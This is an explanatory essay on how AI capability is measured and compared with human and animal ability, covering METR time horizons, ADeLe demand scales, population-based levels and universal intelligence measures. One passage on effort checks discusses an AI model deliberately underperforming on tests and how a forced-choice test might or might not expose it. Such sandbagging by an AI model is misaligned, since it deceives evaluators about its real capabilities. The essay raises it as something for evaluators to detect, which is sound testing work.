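The time people take to complete the same task varies widely. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 per cent of those estimates fall within a factor of four. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more had measured human times, so most of the long tasks depend on such estimates.

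METR also leaves out failed attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish the task, but METR found that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that counting the failures would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't affect the rate of growth, though an error that grows with the length of the task could. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

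The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5.

By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks, which left little data to determine the upper end of their fitted curves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it dropped to 50 per cent success only at longer tasks. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were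 unreliable.

METR published a new version of its task suite, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. At the seven-month doubling time METR found in 2025, the increase would be a little over threefold. The longer tasks relieve the saturation, but the human times are less reliable because most of them are estimates.

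### Whether a doubled horizon is a doubled ability

The steep upward curve in a graph of time horizons against release dates could reflect steady gains in capability, although many people read it as exponential growth. The time a person needs for a task may itself grow exponentially with the task's difficulty. If each extra level of difficulty doubles that time, and models gain one level every four months, their time horizon doubles every four months even though the level they reach rises at a constant rate.

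| Month | Level at which the model succeeds half the time | Human time at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 64 minutes |
| 8 | 7 | 128 minutes |
| 12 | 8 | 256 minutes |

Under METR's formula, each doubling of the model's horizon can be read as the same amount of improvement. If *C* stands for log *h* and *D* for log *t*, the formula becomes *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Exponential growth in *h* and linear growth in *C* are then two descriptions of the same data.

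*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides some evidence on how well the descriptions match. It uses the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to jointly estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. After rescaling, the estimated abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, sharing 99.6 per cent of their variation. The exponential growth in horizons therefore corresponds to very nearly linear growth in estimated ability.

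The estimated abilities don't establish that ability "really" grows linearly, because they depend on the logistic curve. Lewis's criticism of Epoch AI's index therefore applies to them too. The objection still holds against treating the exponential graph as proof of exponential growth in capability.

Hours still have an advantage over index points. They have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model can complete tasks twice as long as another. That doesn't necessarily make the first model twice as capable or useful. METR notes that an AI with a doubled horizon might need human help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

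Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily among tasks that last days or weeks. There is also some doubt about what a very long horizon would mean, because most projects that take people months involve working with others, and METR's original suite contained no task that required a conversation with a person.

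### What human time leaves out

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 per cent success rate therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83 per cent of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The standard model, in which human time and the system's ability determine the chance of success, predicts about 60 per cent.

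The gaps between kinds of work are much larger. METR reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On tests of video understanding, human time barely predicted which tasks AI systems would fail, so horizons are not very informative there. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates horizons for a set of mathematical programming problems, treats them as summaries of results on one benchmark, which also depend on the human baseline. A model has many horizons, and "its time horizon" usually means the one in software.

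Even within software and research, the tasks in the original suite were unusually tidy, because a program had to be able to mark them. The November update added some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

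In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam argues that the tidy tasks are badly misleading. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their employees use AI, Naam estimates that the horizon on this work at an 80 per cent success rate is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, but METR didn't measure those horizons. Naam converted them from scores on Epoch AI's index. Some of the gap may come from that conversion, and some from employees' requests that no one could have fulfilled. The direction of the gap is more believable than its size, since METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

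METR's time horizons also depend on who is timed. METR times people who have never seen the project before, much like a new contractor. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would finish sooner, so the model's horizon in that person's hours would be shorter, and in the best engineers' hours it would be shorter still. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating task difficulty from models' results and converting it into human time, which avoids timing people on every new benchmark. This would be much cheaper, but the conversion could go wrong on an unfamiliar kind of task, and surely would on video. The estimated times would also depend partly on the models they were supposed to measure.

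### Eighteen demands instead of one

Tasks of equal length can be hard for different reasons, so it makes sense to measure those reasons separately. ADeLe, the method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, does this with 18 scales. Each scale covers one kind of demand, such as attention, knowledge or quantitative reasoning, and has a rubric that describes how much of it a question requires at each level from 0 to 5 or above. A language model applies the rubrics to the text of each question, without access to other models' answers. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and used them to test 15 language models.

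A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which its success rate falls to one half. For example, if a model correctly answers 70 per cent of questions at level 3 of a scale and 30 per cent at level 4, its ability on that scale is about 3.5. The model's abilities on the 18 scales make up its ability profile.

The next table compares one model's profile with the demands of one question, using four scales to keep it short. The numbers are invented.

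| Scale | Model's ability | Question's demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The model will probably fail, because the question requires quantitative reasoning two levels above the point where the model succeeds half the time. Knowing a great deal or understanding people well won't help it calculate. Comparing totals would predict success, since the model's abilities add up to 9 and the question's demands to only 5. A model with abilities of 1, 5, 2 and 1 also has a total of 9, but it should usually succeed because it exceeds every demand by one level. A single scale of general capability would put these two models in the same place.

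Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Predictions based on the 18 demands were better than those of systems that worked directly from the questions' text, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks that the predictors hadn't trained on. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over between tasks, which a benchmark's average score often doesn't, but weaker evidence that each scale measures what its name suggests. A scale labelled "metacognition" could predict failures well even if it mostly tracked how complicated a question was.

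The main strength of these scales is that a question's demands stay the same when stronger models arrive, because nobody uses the models' scores to set them. However, the rubrics are built from human concepts, so they can omit the demand that matters most to a different architecture. For example, counting the letters in a short word demands almost nothing by human standards, but a language model that receives the word as one or two tokens must first recover the spelling, which no ordinary list of mental abilities includes. The ratings would predict success on such questions, but older models often failed them. Testers could add a rubric for spelling out tokens, but only after the failures had led them to look for the cause.

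A profile also doesn't produce an overall ranking. Unless one system leads on all 18 scales, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each scale. An employer can base the weights on what the job requires, but there is no comparable basis for choosing weights for general capability.

### Levels based on the world's population

Level 3 in knowledge and level 3 in attention have the same number, but they needn't be equally hard to reach. Romero and colleagues compare the problem with measuring the power of a mill and a light bulb, for which horsepower provides a common unit. Their unit for abilities is rarity among humans. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task, its level is

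$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

The base *B* is the factor by which the share of humanity that could do a task shrinks from one level to the next. With a base of 10, a task that half of humanity could do is at level −log₁₀(0.5), or about 0.3, and a task that one person in a thousand could do is at level 3. An AI system at level 3 on a scale could do half of the tasks on that scale that only one person in a thousand can do, which is a more precise claim than "human-level".

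Nobody has given a reasoning test to a random sample of humanity, so *p* must be estimated. Romero and colleagues started with published results from school tests, adult reasoning tests and similar sources, and asked five language models to extrapolate from them. Each prompt contained the question and its correct answer, a description of the people who had taken the test, their success rate, and a description of the population whose success rate the model should estimate. For the world population, the model had to allow for people's ages, schooling, health and languages, and for how much they forget after leaving school. Romero and colleagues worded each prompt in 27 ways to see whether the phrasing affected the estimates.

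They checked the method on cases where they knew the answer. They gave the models the success rate of one group, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who had taken the test. On a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, the models' estimates were off by an average of 3 or 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points if they had assumed that everyone did as well as the group.

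On TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for schoolchildren in dozens of countries, the estimates were wrong by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' unadjusted rates, so the language models had made the ordering of the questions worse. This is the more worrying result, because countries and school systems differ far more in TIMSS than in ICAR, and more still in the world as a whole. The check was also easier than the real task, since each group was part of the population whose success rate the model had to estimate. Romero and colleagues report that errors grew with cultural distance, and they expect better models to reduce them.

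Small errors in *p* matter most for difficult tasks. If the true share is 50 per cent, an error of up to 4 percentage points in either direction puts the estimated level between 0.27 and 0.34. If the true share is 5 per cent, the same error puts it between 1.05 and 2, a range of almost a whole level. The method is therefore least precise for the rare abilities on which people most want to compare experts with AI.

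### When equal levels aren't equal

The original ADeLe scales all assumed a base of 10, so a tenth as many people should succeed at each level as at the one below. Romero and colleagues tested this by comparing the rubrics' levels with their estimates of *p*. For each scale, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher, so that the difficulty was less likely to come from another demand.

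| Scale | Estimated base | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much material a task involves) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |

The last column follows from the formula, since *p* is 1/*B*³ at level 3. On these estimates, a system at level 3 for both volume and knowledge would be extraordinary by human standards in how much material it can handle, but only fairly unusual in what it knows. A profile drawn with the original levels would show the two as equal. After adjusting the scales, Romero and colleagues found that current AI models are stronger, relative to people, in knowledge than in other abilities.

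Some scales couldn't be adjusted in this way. For comprehension and for spatial reasoning, the estimated base was close to 1, so people were about as likely to succeed on questions with high ratings as on those with low ones. A logarithm to base 1 doesn't exist, so changing the units can't fix this. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels down and finding harder questions for the top of the scale. The rubrics may also fail to track what people find difficult. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions with higher ratings even seemed slightly easier, probably because very few questions were at levels 3 and 4.

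Romero and colleagues defend measuring human and artificial abilities in units taken from humans by pointing out that people could define the foot as the average length of a human foot and then use it to measure other things. This answers the charge of circularity, but a table has a length regardless of the unit used to measure it, whereas the share of people who can solve a problem is a fact about people. That share applies to an AI system only if the problems people find harder are also harder for the system. Romero and colleagues cite research in which people's and language models' errors correlated on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. Such a correlation makes the scale useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a level means the same for both.

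The size of the human population also limits the scale. With a base of 10 and a world population of about eight billion, a task that only one living person could do is at level 9.9. A task that nobody can do has no finite level, even if a machine can do it easily.

### Animals and machines without language

None of these three scales requires the test-taker to use language. A crow could attempt tasks for which people's times are known, or tasks that a given share of people can do. But people's times and success rates may not predict what a crow finds hard.

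METR's time horizon formula works only if success becomes rarer as the time a human needs for the task increases. A bird that stores food might show the opposite pattern. It might find thousands of seeds it hid months earlier, which would take a person days, if it were possible at all, but fail to work out that food is behind a screen after a container has passed behind it, which takes a person seconds. A bird with this pattern has no time horizon. Robots are easier to place, at least within one kind of work, because a robot that can't fill a kettle won't make coffee either. Even so, Nguyen and Fithian suspect that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robots.

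World-population levels work less well for animals. If 999 people in 1,000 can find food after an invisible displacement, that task is at level 0.0004. Matching a new shape to a sample would be about as low. Comparative psychologists use tasks like these to tell species apart, and the scale would place nearly all of them in its first hundredth. Catching a moth in the dark by its echo, which bats do every night, would be above the top of the scale.

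Rating demands is more promising, since a rater could assess a task that contains no words. The rubrics would need much finer steps at the low end, perhaps based on how many cups there are or how long the food stays hidden. They would also need new scales for senses such as smell. The rater would have to notice demands that people don't feel, such as the effort a dog needs to ignore a moving container.

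Researchers could then check each scale by testing whether different species find its tasks harder in the same order. Two tasks in the Primate Cognition Test Battery would fail this check if they shared a scale. Children did much better at seeing which cup a person was trying to reach than at raking in a reward with a stick, while chimpanzees did better with the stick, so the two tasks would need separate scales. If the same thing happened with most pairs of tasks, there would be nearly as many scales as tasks, and a profile would be little more than a list of test results.

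## A mathematical measure meant for every possible agent

METR's hours, the ADeLe rubrics and the world-population levels all take their units or concepts from people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that makes no reference to humans. They condensed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, which says that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

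### Building the formula

An agent, written *π*, is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written *μ*, is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they didn't want to assume that a machine understands language, much as animal trainers use them because they can't explain a task to a rat.

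In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess earns half a point in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, so the total can never exceed 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time and expects a total of 0.5. An agent that always guesses "two" expects 0.25. This expected total is the agent's value in the environment, *V*(*π*, *μ*).

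A "wide range" of environments means every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complex ones. The complexity of an environment, *K*(*μ*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 1/1,024.

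The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is best. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula that also fits those numbers gives 58.

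The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

### Two agents, three environments

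A toy version of the measure needs only three environments, each with two buttons. In the first, pressing the left button always earns a reward. In the second, the agent has to press a different button each time to earn one. In the third, it has to press whichever button has just lit up. Agent A tends to stick with a button that has earned a reward, while agent B tends to switch buttons and follow lights.

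| Environment | Shortest program (bits) | Weight | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Switching | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lights | 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A's score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.50. B's is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.40. A is therefore more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments.

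The program lengths depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer or programming language used to write the programs. In another language with a built-in command for switching, the switching environment would take one bit and the left-button environment two, so their weights would swap.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Agent B | 0.40 | 0.55 |

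B is now ahead. Neither agent has changed, and no program has become longer or shorter by more than one bit.

### How far the choice of machine reaches

Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter admitted that the order of agents could still change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But a fixed number of bits can matter a great deal, since ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that only predict, whose guarantees keep the same form on a new machine but can contain large constants.

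Bad initial assumptions are a worse problem for agents than for predictors. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed, so it can recover from them, but an agent that avoids an action never learns what that action would have led to.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used this to show how badly the measure can go wrong. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent being tested acts exactly like that one, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. A program can simulate this environment, so the sum includes it. On a machine where that program is short enough, the environment outweighs nearly all the others, and the agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. A similar construction gives AIXI a score close to zero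 on a machine other than its own. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

We can't avoid weighting the environments by looking for an agent that dominates another, meaning one that does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Whenever one agent gains an advantage by acting differently, the other agent's choice earns more reward in some other environment.

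One could object that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that an acceptable machine need only a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily others could simulate them, but the stable set of weights he was looking for doesn't exist. The partial answer in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) is that if some class of machines is especially suited to learning from data, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

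The rigged machines prove that the formula alone guarantees nothing, but experiments are needed to show whether rankings change much between ordinary programming languages.

### Turning the definition into a test

No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can compute *K* for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no method can always detect this.

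In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided calculating *K* by generating programs at random. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so random sampling gives roughly the right weights. They used a language with eight basic symbols, added a command for randomness, and discarded any program that ran for too long. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

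Legg and Veness tested several learning algorithms, and with 100,000 steps per environment the algorithms ranked in the expected order, with an approximation of AIXI first. The approximation learned slowly, though, and lost its lead in shorter tests. Small changes to the programming language that defined the environments had little effect on the results. This is mild evidence that a simple machine gives sensible results, but Legg and Veness tried only small variations on one language, and all their agents were programs designed to learn from rewards.

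Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, objected to the weights. By their estimate, the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95 per cent of the weight, so a genius who was careless with trivial problems would score badly. Capping the total reward also makes the first few steps count most. In the coin game above, the first three rounds contain seven-eighths of the points, which leaves few points for an agent that needs time to learn.

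Their alternative replaces *K* with a version of Levin's complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps then counts as 30 bits. This makes the complexity computable, because a short program that runs forever no longer counts as simple. They also exclude environments in which the agent's actions eventually stop affecting its reward. The test begins with easy environments and adapts to the test-taker. The tester can stop it at any time and still have an estimate.

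### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to 20 students and staff from a university department. They also gave it to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that records how much reward each action has led to in each situation.

Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in repeating patterns, Good leaving positive rewards and Evil leaving negative ones. The test-taker could see both but didn't know which was which, and had between 20 and 80 moves to find the rewards. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them a hint the algorithm didn't have. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and random play would average zero.

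People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published statistics are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for people to one of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, and the link between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning.

People and Q-learning were not tested under equal conditions. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept a good one, while people had only the instructions. However, people could carry over what they learned from one environment to the next, and Q-learning started from scratch each time.

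Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test wasn't general enough, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They suspected that the universal weighting favours simple patterns and excludes rich interaction, and they wanted environments that reward social abilities and knowledge built up over time. They also warned that a test can be valid for humans and for machines separately without measuring both on the same scale, which is the problem of measurement invariance.

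Their diagnosis is plausible. However, they doubted the result because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Almost everyone would agree, but that belief comes from what people can do in the human world, and the measure was meant not to use humans as the standard. Legg and Hutter accepted in 2007 that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses. Someone who fully accepts their definition can't reject a test merely because people do badly on it.

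### Chollet's case for a human standard

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet deliberately kept humans as the reference point. He also objected to measuring skill alone, because developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Players who weren't champions found ways to beat it within days of its public release.

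Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows (its priors), how much it has practised (its experience) and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that becomes more skilful is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, but it does not adjust for built-in knowledge.

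Chollet's argument for a human standard begins with the No Free Lunch theorem. If every possible problem counts equally, all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average. One method can outperform others only over a limited range of problems, so a measure of intelligence has to specify that range. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, since a fit person is good at many sports but would be helpless on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. Chollet thinks human tasks are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully, so a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

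Legg and Hutter never weighted all problems equally, so the theorem doesn't refute their measure. It shows that any advantage one agent has over another in that measure comes from the weights. Chollet's word "necessary" is too strong, since researchers could choose the tasks that matter to crows.

To make comparisons fair, Chollet designed ARC-AGI to assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

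Priors and experience are also hard to separate in a language model. Suppose a person and a model both master a new game in ten rounds. If the model's training text counts as experience, the model needed vastly more experience than the person did. If the text counts as prior knowledge, like what evolution gave the person, the two learned equally fast, but Chollet's rules would then exclude the model for starting with too much prior knowledge. His formal version also assumes a fixed reference machine, so it has the same problem as the earlier measure.

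### Which arbitrary choice is easier to defend

Leaving humans out has advantages. The formula applies to agents with any body or senses, and its assumptions are precise enough for a critic to change one and recalculate the ranking. But it doesn't remove contextual variables such as hunger. A goldfish that isn't hungry won't work for food, and the formula would score its lack of interest as low intelligence.

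The measure replaces an arbitrary choice of tasks with an arbitrary choice of programming language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify favoring simple ones. The razor is a rule about what to believe, and someone can follow it while caring far more about success at surgery than at pressing the left button. To make the measure calculable, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, which brings back the problem of two tests with no agreed weights.

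A human standard is easier to defend for most purposes, because people can say why they care about its tasks. Few could justify making intelligence depend on whether a programming language has a short command for switching buttons. A ranking that doesn't rely on a human standard would be more persuasive if it held in several languages that different researchers had chosen before seeing any scores, and if it included people and animals as well as learning algorithms.

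## How to design and report a comparison

Every measure of capability depends on the choice of tasks, conditions and weights. Testers can make these choices before seeing any scores, check how much they affect the result, and claim no more than the evidence supports. Much of the best advice on how to do this comes from research on animals and infants.

### Advice from comparative and developmental psychology

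Rane and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o on transitive inference, offer AI researchers five principles:

1. Design controls like an adversary, looking for other ways to pass the test.
2. Vary the stimuli to see whether the success survives.
3. Study how a system fails as well as how often.
4. Separate claims about behaviour from claims about the mechanism that produces it.
5. Meet the system where it is, by removing obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability.

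Animal researchers use the word "functional" to separate behaviour from the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey, and do so less as the pups grow up. Rane and colleagues call this functional teaching, because it works like teaching although nobody has shown that the adults keep track of what the pups know. In the same sense, a language model that passes false-belief tests could have a functional theory of mind.

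Mitchell makes six largely similar recommendations that focus more on the experimenter. People readily see human feelings in other creatures; for example, a monkey that seems to be smiling is in fact terrified. Mitchell also wants researchers to publish negative results and repeat one another's experiments, work that AI conferences often dismiss as "incremental".

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz organise their advice around two errors, missing an ability and crediting one that isn't there. Testers can reduce the risk of the first by varying the test conditions, and of the second by ruling out other explanations. The paper warns that the right explanation may be counterintuitive, because it wouldn't normally apply to a person.

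These researchers all recommend controls, fair conditions and reporting more than a total score, but they differ over whether to worry more about overrating or underrating ability. Rane and colleagues recommend Morgan's canon, and Mitchell defends "killjoy" explanations, which attribute a result to a less impressive ability. Voudouris and colleagues give the two errors equal weight. The right balance depends on the decision being made. A hospital that overrates a system may harm patients, while a regulator that underrates one may overlook a dangerous ability.

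This advice is incomplete because it doesn't cover how to combine scores from different tasks or how to check that a test measures the same thing in each group.

### Seven steps and an invented example

The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the construct and the decision that the comparison serves.
2. List the contextual variables for each system.
3. Adapt the test to each system and vary the conditions.
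4. Add controls for each system's likely shortcuts.
5. Use several dissimilar tasks.
6. Compare errors and learning as well as scores.
7. Check measurement invariance before pooling scores.

The example for these steps, including all its scores, is fictional. A company decorates walls with rows of coloured tiles. Customers explain what they want by sending three pairs of rows, each showing a row before and after some change, such as swapping red and blue or moving every third tile to the end. The job is to work out the rule and apply it to a new row. The company wants to know whether to give this job to its staff, a language model or a small recursive network.

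### Purpose and conditions

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory of what capability is, usually an unstated one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, suggest starting with the claim, which may concern a criterion that testers can observe directly or a construct that they can't. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was tested. For example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can also solve textbook algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

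The tile company's construct is the ability to learn a rule from a few examples. To make its decision, the company needs to measure only a criterion, the share of customers' puzzles that each candidate solves. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting standards of evidence before testing where possible, so the company decides in advance that a system must solve 70 per cent of new puzzles to be worth using.

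The contextual variables come next. According to Schubiger and colleagues, a test is fair to animals only if each one can perceive the material, can handle the apparatus and wants to take part. Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind, for example, so some experimenters used yellow and blue objects. The company's staff may need instructions and practice. The language model may do better with letters than with pictures, and its score may depend on how long it can reason.

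The small network's list is less obvious. The network works like the Tiny Recursive Model. For that model, Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 copies of each ARC puzzle by recolouring, rotating and shifting it. The model answered every copy, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that this voting added substantially to the score, so a test that allowed only one pass would underrate the network.

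Effort needs its own check. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how neuropsychologists use separate tests to find out whether a low memory score reflects poor memory. One is a recognition test with two options per question. Someone who guesses on 50 such questions will get 15 or fewer right only about once in 300 attempts, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The same test could expose a model that underperforms by choosing too many wrong answers, but not one that keeps its score at chance.

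Researchers disagree about whether to adapt the test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing awareness in artificial systems, proposes measuring the same ability with a task adapted to each system. Goto (2025), a comparative psychologist, thinks a completely identical task is impossible across species and wants tests to match in function rather than appearance.

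Running both a common procedure and an adapted one is worthwhile. The common procedure shows what happens if a system simply replaces a person, and the adapted one gives a better idea of what each can do. A large difference between the two results is also worth reporting.

People also need test conditions adapted to them. In 2007, young chimpanzees beat human adults at remembering numerals that the experimenters had masked, but people who later practised the task did as well as the chimpanzees or better. Goto also cites an experiment in which adults scored at chance on a transitive inference test when they weren't aware that the items formed an ordered list. GPT-4o did about as badly when it learnt from feedback alone, so the human result makes its failure look less specific to machines.

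In the company's first test, the network, the staff and the language model all see the puzzles as pictures, get no practice and have one attempt. The network has already trained on 1,000 puzzles built from ten kinds of rule, because it can't do anything without training. It scores 85 per cent, the staff 70 and the language model 45. The company then gives the staff practice and paper, gives the language model one letter per tile and more time to reason, and decides the network's answer by vote. The network now scores 88 per cent, the staff 82 and the language model 86. The language model has moved from far behind the others to roughly level with them without learning anything new.

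The company should vary these conditions both separately and together, since the pigeons in the matching task needed two changes at once. It should also vary the wording of its instructions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which paraphrasing the prompt could give the same model an almost opposite personality profile.

### Shortcuts and other tasks

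Each candidate might use a different shortcut. The network was trained on all ten kinds of rule and may only need to recognise which one applies. The language model's training data may include similar puzzles, or the model may exploit the letters that stand for colours. The company therefore asks an outsider to write new kinds of rule, and changes the letter code for every puzzle. It also includes a few puzzles without the three pairs of rows, which should make them unsolvable, and no candidate solves them.

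The network can't attempt a puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples, so the company also lets it train on the examples for the new rules. Without that training, the test would have measured prior knowledge instead of learning.

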